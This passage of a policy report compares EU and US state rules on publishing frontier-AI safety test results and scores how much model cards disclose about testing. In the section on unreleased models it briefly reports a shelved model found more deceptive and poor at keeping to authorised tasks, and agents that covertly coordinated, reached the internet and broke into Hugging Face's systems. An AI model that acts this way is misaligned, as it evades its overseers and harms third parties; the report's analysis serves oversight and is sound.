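The pattern suggests influence but cannot establish how much. The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft, and they may have agreed that parts of the draft went beyond the Act. They also received legal advice from the AI Office, which could have led them to the same conclusion without any lobbying. They gave similar reasons for dropping the measure on user numbers and for the condition on publication, writing each time that the Act did not require the practice and that companies already followed it or probably did.

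The documents give stronger evidence of the developers' influence on the loosening before the second draft than on the later condition on publication. The drafters attributed the earlier change to provider feedback.

Microsoft's filings cast some doubt on the simplest explanation, that the big companies fought above all to avoid publication. In its February paper, Microsoft criticises technical documentation at length but does not mention Commitment 21. In its five-page April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asks for changes to outside assessment, the documentation form and incident reporting, but does not mention public transparency. Microsoft may have been content with the new condition, or it may never have cared much about the commitment.

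The condition did not satisfy the industry either. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and its reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Google still worried about exposing trade secrets when it agreed to sign the final Code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025).

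### Access and bargaining power

Developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. The chairs held workshops only for developers, while other participants could submit written comments and attend plenary meetings, where few had time to speak. The chairs could also meet separately with any group that asked. Article 56(3) of the Act gives this arrangement some support, since it allows the AI Office to invite developers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics may "support the process". Developers also know the technology best and are the only ones who can sign the code.

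That last fact gave the companies bargaining power, because a code that the leading ones refused to sign would have embarrassed the Commission and been of little practical use. The Commission had some power too. It could have imposed common rules by implementing act if the process had failed, and companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information. Both sides had reason to settle, and the drafters finished more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025.

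Companies also appealed to Europe's economic worries. Google told members of the Bundestag that the Code could badly damage the EU's competitiveness in AI and contradicted the Commission's aim of simplifying its rules. Companies had asked for the AI Act itself to be delayed, but the Commission refused that July, as Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. That refusal makes it harder to explain the weaker publication duty as a general surrender to industry, although a publication duty may have been easier to give up than a statutory deadline.

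### The final week

The dispute became public only days before the Code was published on 10 July. The open letter of 4 July described the changes announced the previous day as a "deletion" of the public transparency provisions. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers protested against the provisions' "last-minute removal" on 9 July. However, the published Code still commits signatories to publishing summaries where necessary.

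The critics may have meant the loss of a separate commitment, or the drafters may have restored a reduced version during the week. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), in summarizing the letter, describes the measures in the final text as "limited", which is weak evidence that some measures had survived all along.

The drafters' cuts between March and July are clearer. Under Measure II.16.1 of the third draft, a developer that had to publish could do so by releasing its framework and either the Model Report or a similar document. That document was to cover the assessment method, including details showing that the tests were rigorous, along with the results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. The final Code specifies high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and no longer mentions the method or the reasons for release.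 The drafters also dropped the weighing test for commercial redactions, which had survived in the third draft.

These later cuts are hard to explain as an attempt to align the Code with the Act. Once a developer has found that publication is necessary to reduce a risk, Article 55 supports publishing whatever information serves that purpose, and outsiders often need to know the method to judge the result. The drafters may have wanted to shorten the text, lighten the burden on developers, or attract signatories.

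Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that developers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He and four colleagues from Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands also blamed the Commission for allowing the late removals. Leading members of the Parliament nevertheless described the result as a compromise that kept the core protections despite "intense lobbying, time pressure, and geopolitical tensions".

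Benifei's remark is an informed opinion about the outcome, but it doesn't identify who asked for which change in the final weeks. The chairs who drafted the Code would know more, but they signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office gives written approval.

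## What must developers publish under the laws now in force?

California made publication a legal requirement in September 2025, two months after the EU adopted only a conditional commitment. Large developers must now publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with every new frontier model, whether or not they think it necessary. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that closely follow California's, but neither had taken effect by early December 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the leading federal proposals would override all three state laws.

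### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. In the full text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

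The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, but only "large" developers have to publish anything about risk tests. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with revenue below that limit could therefore train an extremely capable model and publish only seven basic items: its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that another law might then be needed.

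The Act also covers only a narrow set of dangers, which it calls catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers need not report tests for other problems, such as bias, bad medical advice or harm to children, unless those tests bear on a catastrophic risk.

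Each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot raise a threshold that a new model has crossed without disclosing the change.

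Test results belong in a separate document, the transparency report, which is due before or at the same time as the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework;
- the results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

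A system card or model card that contains this information is enough. The Act encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports.

### How much detail does a summary need?

SB 53 does not define "summary" and has no rule on the number of attempts, elicitation methods or sample test items. The legislature called for standardised reporting, but the law in effect provides only a list of headings.

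Kestrel, the fictional model from the EU comparison, solved 20% of its hacking exercises on the first attempt and 48% within five, below its developer's threshold of 50% within five. If Kestrel were large enough and its developer rich enough for SB 53 to apply, the developer would have to publish a summary of the hacking assessment and its result. That is more than the EU Code guarantees, but, as under the Code, a single sentence stating that Kestrel stayed below the threshold might be enough.

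Two other provisions make it harder to hide the 48%. The developer must describe in its published framework how it defines and assesses its thresholds, so a careful reader might learn that the threshold is based on five attempts. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that printed the 20% beside the 50% threshold without mentioning that the two figures were based on different numbers of attempts would risk violating that ban.

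The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that reports its methods candidly has little to fear from an honest mistake. Without this exception, the ban might have discouraged developers from giving details, because the state could challenge every extra figure they volunteered.

Unlike Measure 10.2 of the EU Code, California's law requires developers to explain their redactions. A developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. However, a developer that has to publish only a summary rarely needs to redact anything, because it can leave out details such as an elicitation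 technique without marking or explaining the omission.

### What California receives in confidence, and what it can enforce

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. These submissions are exempt from the state's public records law, though from January 2027 the office must produce anonymised yearly reports on the incidents.

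Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a compliant report and failing to follow the developer's own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest companies it is trivial. Bad publicity or a finding that a company had misled the public would probably deter it more than the fine.

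SB 53 does not require independent audits. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that would have required yearly audits from 2030, which would have given the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to state how far those assessors took part, so a developer could comply by reporting that none did.

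*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three state laws. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and twelve co-authors make the related argument that SB 53 produces evidence for later policy. They also say California still has to settle what detail frameworks should contain. On this view, lawmakers left "summary" vague partly on purpose, since a reporting format fixed in 2025 might have been a bad one. But the vagueness also reduces the evidence the law can produce, because later policymakers will have trouble comparing summaries that developers wrote in different ways.

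### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California acted. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that repeats most of SB 53 nearly word for word. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

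New York's law matches California's in its definitions, its thresholds, the contents of the release report and the grounds for redaction. Under both laws, risk assessments for internal use go to the state in confidence. A report that complies with California's law will therefore usually comply with New York's.

New York's law differs from California's in small ways, most of which require more disclosure. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

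The amended Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, funded by the large developers. Every two years these developers must file a statement of their ownership, addresses and contacts, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. These filings don't cover testing, but the office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where they would serve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use that power to require developers to state the number of attempts behind each score. SB 53 gives no Californian agency a comparable power, so California's lawmakers would have to amend SB 53 to do the same.

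### Illinois adds an audit

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act goes significantly further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor with demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer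 may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, and the audit method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the state the same redacted copy, so the Act guarantees full access only to the auditor.

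This is a compliance audit, in which the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, published the required summaries and avoided misleading statements. The auditor does not have to repeat any tests or judge their quality. If Kestrel's developer had promised five attempts and made five, it would pass the audit, even if a competent attacker would make 50. The audit could still help readers a good deal, because an auditor who has seen the unredacted results can tell whether a published summary is fair. In California, nobody outside the company can do that.

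Suitable auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that ordinary auditing firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence. Other states have begun to work on the problem. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California passed two laws in 2026 to develop standards for AI auditors and set up a compulsory register of them, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing. California's SB 53 does not require developers to undergo such audits.

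Illinois also requires developers to provide the summaries in their release reports in a machine-readable format, to make the claims easier to verify. This would help researchers collect results from many reports, but it would not make vague statements more specific.

Illinois's framework duty begins in January 2028, but the law sets no separate starting date for the duty to publish a report at release. Latham & Watkins gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect. If the reporting duty starts then, developers must publish a summary of assessments under their frameworks a year before Illinois requires them to have a framework. This matters little in practice because the same companies already need a framework for California.

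### The EU since August 2026

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the EU Code includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the conditional commitment to publish.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine developers until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the EU can fine a large developer far more than any of the three states can.

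The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, did not postpone these duties. It delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, until December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned apps that create fake nude images. Neither change requires anyone to publish test results.

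The stronger enforcement therefore does more to help the AI Office see evaluation results than to help the public see them. The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses to give the AI Office its results, but it would have to show that publication was necessary before it could penalise a signatory for not publishing them.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether signatories have published summaries under Measure 10.2. The Code creates no register of summaries, and a signatory that judges publication unnecessary does not have to announce its decision. A system card from 2026 might fulfil the Code, SB 53 or neither, if the company was just continuing an earlier practice. This uncertainty matters less than it did for the largest models, because Europeans can also read the reports that California requires developers to post on public websites. European readers still depend on the Code's conditional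 requirement for models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and for developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

### The rules side by side

| What the public must receive | EU Code signatories | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |
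| Safety framework | Summary, if necessary | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Risk results at release | High-level description, if necessary | Summary | Summary | Machine-readable summary |
| Number of attempts, tools and other test settings | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sample test items | No | No | No | No |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
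| Reasons for redactions | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit report | No | No | No | Yes, redacted |
| Risk assessments for internal use | No | No, confidential summary to the state | No, confidential summary to the state | No, confidential summary to the state |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaches of the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

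The state columns describe the duties of large developers. The state laws clearly require developers to disclose two of the five layers, in summary form: that they ran an assessment, and what the result was. Developers will usually also include their conclusion about the danger, because their frameworks tie results to thresholds. None of the laws clearly requires developers to describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to check the conclusion, and none requires samples.

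### Models that a developer doesn't release

All three state laws require the public report only when a developer deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore train a model, find that it behaves badly, and use it internally or abandon it without publishing anything about the tests.

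OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The public learned of the poor results from a company statement and from journalists. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a report, because it had not deployed the model. If OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risks of using the model internally, it would have had to send California a confidential summary.

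There is a reasonable case for waiting until release to require disclosure. The public cannot use a shelved model, and a developer that withholds one has done what a safety framework is meant to ensure. Having to publish every failure would reveal the developer's product plans and might discourage it from running tests that could embarrass it. Reports on dozens of abandoned versions would also make it harder to find the few that readers need.

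But unreleased models can do harm. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. He describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards and tested the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

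The developer didn't have to publish a release report for that research model either. It might not even have had to report the break-in confidentially. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody would count only if the model had deceived its developer in this way.

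Results from shelved models also help readers interpret the results of released ones. Suppose that a test of honesty is imperfect, and a deceptive model passes it by luck 10% of the time. If a developer tests one deceptive model, a pass is unlikely. If it tests ten and releases the first that passes, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

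A reader who sees only the passing result cannot tell these cases apart. The same problem arises when a score is reported without the number of attempts, except that here each attempt is a whole model. Developers normally try to find the cause of a failure and fix it, and there is no sign that OpenAI merely tried again until a model passed. But developers may also adjust a model until it does well on the tests they have, which can produce a similar error.

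OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a report on that model at its release. The law's list of what the report must contain doesn't mention earlier candidates, so OpenAI had no clear duty to explain what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 or how the tests had changed in between.

Lawmakers could narrow the gap without requiring a report on every experiment. For instance, they could require developers to state in the release report whether they withheld an earlier candidate because of its test results. They could also require a public summary once a developer has used a model extensively inside the company for a fixed period. New York's new office might be able to adopt either rule under its power to add publication requirements.

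### Federal bills and pre-emption

Federal law could remove the state duties. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the White House released a policy framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the standard would override state AI rules and that two attempts in Congress to do this had already failed. By June the states were pressing ahead while Congress had stalled (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). That month Trump signed another order, setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

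The main congressional proposals come from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released a discussion draft in June 2026, and Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) reports that they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The act would require independent evaluators, who would have to meet official requirements, to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. It would pre-empt SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law but leave in place state rules on matters such as child safety. A wider draft by the same two members, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that this draft had not yet been introduced. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed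 by then will lapse.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would also require outside evaluation and pre-empt state laws on frontier AI, but Hashim considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Part of that concern also applies to Illinois, where the developer chooses and pays its auditor and the state does not license auditors.

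Critics objected just as strongly to the draft's rules for stopping a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would cause to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He also thought the draft would probably make such orders harder to get than they are today, because it would bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

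Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim himself says the draft handles company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. A strong role for the courts is also easier to defend if you fear that officials might block a model to punish a company they dislike. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared this more than it feared a government too weak to enforce the rules against everyone.

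The three state laws require almost the same report, and a single system card can satisfy all of them. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies, expects developers' existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for Illinois. Supporters of pre-emption say that developers should not have to comply with a patchwork of state rules, but so far this argument is weak, at least for publication. It could grow stronger if New York's office adds requirements of its own, or if more states legislate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, though it counts them as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

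California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to publish. The Illinois provision is broader and treats a developer as complying with the whole Act to the extent that it meets a designated federal standard. That standard must provide for incident reports and independent audits and must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, but it need not explicitly require publication.

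Pre-emption would go further than any of these clauses. If Congress overrode the state laws and required outside evaluation of developers without requiring them to publish the results, evaluators and officials would learn more about how developers test their models, but the public would lose its only unconditional right to a summary.

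## How much do model and system cards reveal about testing?

The state laws require a summary of risk assessments but leave the detail to the developer, so companies mostly decide what the public learns about testing methods. In their 2025 report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues listed testing before release among the areas where public information was lacking. Several research groups have tried to measure how much is missing, some by scoring whole companies and others by checking test reports line by line.

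### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academic researchers have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. Its 100 indicators each cover a fact that a company could disclose, such as the hardware it used for training or whether it tested for malicious uses before release. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory answer. A company gets a point for each indicator it satisfies. The score measures openness, not good conduct. In 2024, for example, several companies disclosed new information by stating that they used no human labour to create training data.

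| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected what was already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers collected information on the other six |

The averages are not directly comparable. In 2024 companies could earn points for facts they first made public in their submissions, and did so on 16.6 indicators on average. Part of the rise from 37 to 58 therefore reflects a change in how the researchers collected information. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. xAI tied for last place with 14.

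Comparing the same companies over time is somewhat fairer. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The new indicators alone could easily explain the three smallest declines. Mistral and Meta account for 66 of the 93 points lost. The clearest sign of a real retreat is when a company stops publishing information it used to disclose. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

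In the 2025 results, companies tended to disclose that they had evaluated their main models for capabilities and risks. They disclosed much less about how they ran the tests, often too little for an outsider to reproduce them, and only some gave outside testers access before release.

No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is how much of the test material was in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can work out 40% of the other 70. It scores 58%, but would get only 40% of new questions right. In a test of a dangerous ability, overlap makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so disclosing it would sometimes help the company.

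IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies that do so scored consistently higher than those that sell to consumers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

### Late, thin and missing cards in 2025

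An annual score may not show whether a particular model came with a card. In spring and summer 2025, three leading companies released important models without a card.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without a model card. It told the news site TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. That explanation is weak, because the risk to the public depends on who can use a model, not on whether the company calls it experimental. Google published a short card on 16 April, which critics complained had little on dangerous capabilities, and a fuller version on 27 June.

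OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not write a system card because the model was not a frontier model. That explanation has more merit, because OpenAI released the more capable o3 two days later with a detailed card, and in May it added GPT-4.1 to a web page of safety test results. But the company alone decided which of its models counted as frontier.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card dated 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, had said in July that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. For six weeks the public therefore knew that xAI had run tests, but not how, or what they had shown.

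### The latest releases

Anthropic and OpenAI published cards for their newest models promptly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, on 9 November 2026, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a long review of the system card within two days. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model. The card has a section on use inside the company and a change log where readers can see later corrections.

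OpenAI now also documents some specialised models. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a life-sciences model, names eight biological and chemical tests. Eighteen months earlier, the company declined to write a card for GPT-4.1.

Chinese laboratories have generally disclosed less. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in late 2025, it found no account of how DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba had drawn out their models' abilities in tests. A more recent Chinese release, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, came with at least one informative result. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The reduced score was still far above the previous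 model's 33%.

### What a reader needs to check a test

A card published on time may still lack enough detail to check. The STREAM standard sets 28 criteria for the detail that reports on chemical and biological tests should include. McCaslin and colleagues developed the criteria in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Topic | What the developer should report |
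|---|---|
| Relevance | The ability and threat that the test concerns; which results would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability; a sample item with a response |
| Construction and grading | The number of items; their format and scoring; how the developer created and checked the grading criteria |
| Human graders, if any | Who they were; how they graded; how far they agreed |
| Grading by a model, if any | Which model; how it graded; whether anyone compared it with other graders |
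| Elicitation | The exact model version; which safeguards were active and how testers adapted to them; the techniques used to draw out ability |
| Performance | Statistics such as the mean and maximum; uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Human baseline, if any | Who took part and how the developer recruited them; their scores and how their test differed from the model's; how the developer got their best performance |
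| No human baseline | Why one was unsuitable; another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have disproved it, and whether the developer fixed this in advance; a forecast of performance in the near future; the time allowed for studying results before release; notable disagreements |

No test has to meet all 28, because some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to grading by a model.

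Important but less obvious criteria include whether safeguards were on during testing and how long the team had to interpret the results. A model tested only with its safeguards on will look less dangerous than it would after someone found a way around them. Companies often test under commercial deadlines, and a team with two days to study an odd result is more likely to misread it than a team with two weeks.

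The number of items affects how much a score can show. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. If a model simply got each of 21 independent items right or wrong and scored 70%, the 95% margin of error would be about

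1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 21) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 percentage points either way. Bio-Probe actually asks for probabilities, so its margin would differ, but with so few results a small gain over an earlier model could easily be chance. Because OpenAI gave the number, readers know to be careful.

### Three reports against the standard

The most detailed check of cards against STREAM is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which covers the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether the report satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each criterion. They then settled disagreements with a third colleague and invited the companies to object.

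Of the 23 criteria counted in the summary, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, but accounts of individual tests met fewer. OpenAI's account of its modified ProtocolQA test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and its account of a set of long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have disproved its conclusions.

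Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. Each company's report would have been better with both confidence intervals for the scores and a human baseline, but Google gave only the intervals, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave only the baseline.

OpenAI's VCT result shows how a missing explanation can mislead. OpenAI used a format with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement, because both models may already have been near the highest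 score it could usefully measure. OpenAI stated which format it used, but not how the format might affect the comparison. By October 2026, its tests for GPT-Rosalind-6 included a "multi-select" virology test, which suggests it had adopted the harder format.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could not see how capable it was relative to human experts. The analysts added published human scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons is unfair to the humans, because they took the harder format of the VCT while the model took the easier one.

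These results are more than a year old, and all three reports predate STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. The analysts also helped write the standard, and another group might have chosen different criteria. But the analysts deliberately picked relatively detailed reports. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or too little about these tests to score.

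### Elicitation and outside testers

The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers more developers and more kinds of test. The institute found some information on elicitation for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none for Meta, xAI or the three Chinese companies.

Even the three more open companies' test results are hard to compare. Anthropic reported the best of five attempts on long virology tasks. OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts on some hacking challenges, and Google allowed between 10 and 50 attempts in its hacking tests. If a model solves an exercise in 20% of independent attempts, allowing 12 attempts instead of five raises its chance of success from 67% to 93%. OpenAI also wrote that it had used custom training, scaffolding and special prompts "where relevant", but did not specify which it used in which test.

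The Future of Life Institute also asked who outside each company had tested its model. The table below combines its findings with a figure for Anthropic from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Longest access before release | Could testers publish their findings? |
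|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine organisations | Two to three weeks | After company review, for tests before release |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Three to five weeks | Not stated; Google wrote its own reports from their results |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | More than five weeks | After company review |
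| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Not stated | Yes, after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No information | No information | No information |

xAI gave its testers the longest access but did not name them, so nobody else can ask what they found or judge how well qualified they were. The details about xAI and Z.ai came from their answers to the institute's survey, and some of Google's did too. A person who read only the companies' cards would have known less than the table suggests.

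Time matters because testers need to adapt their methods to a new model, fix faults and repeat surprising results. Charnock and colleagues add that most outside testers can only send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. These testers usually cannot inspect the model's internal workings or train it further. If a card names an outside tester without describing this access, readers may put too much confidence in a test that found no problems.

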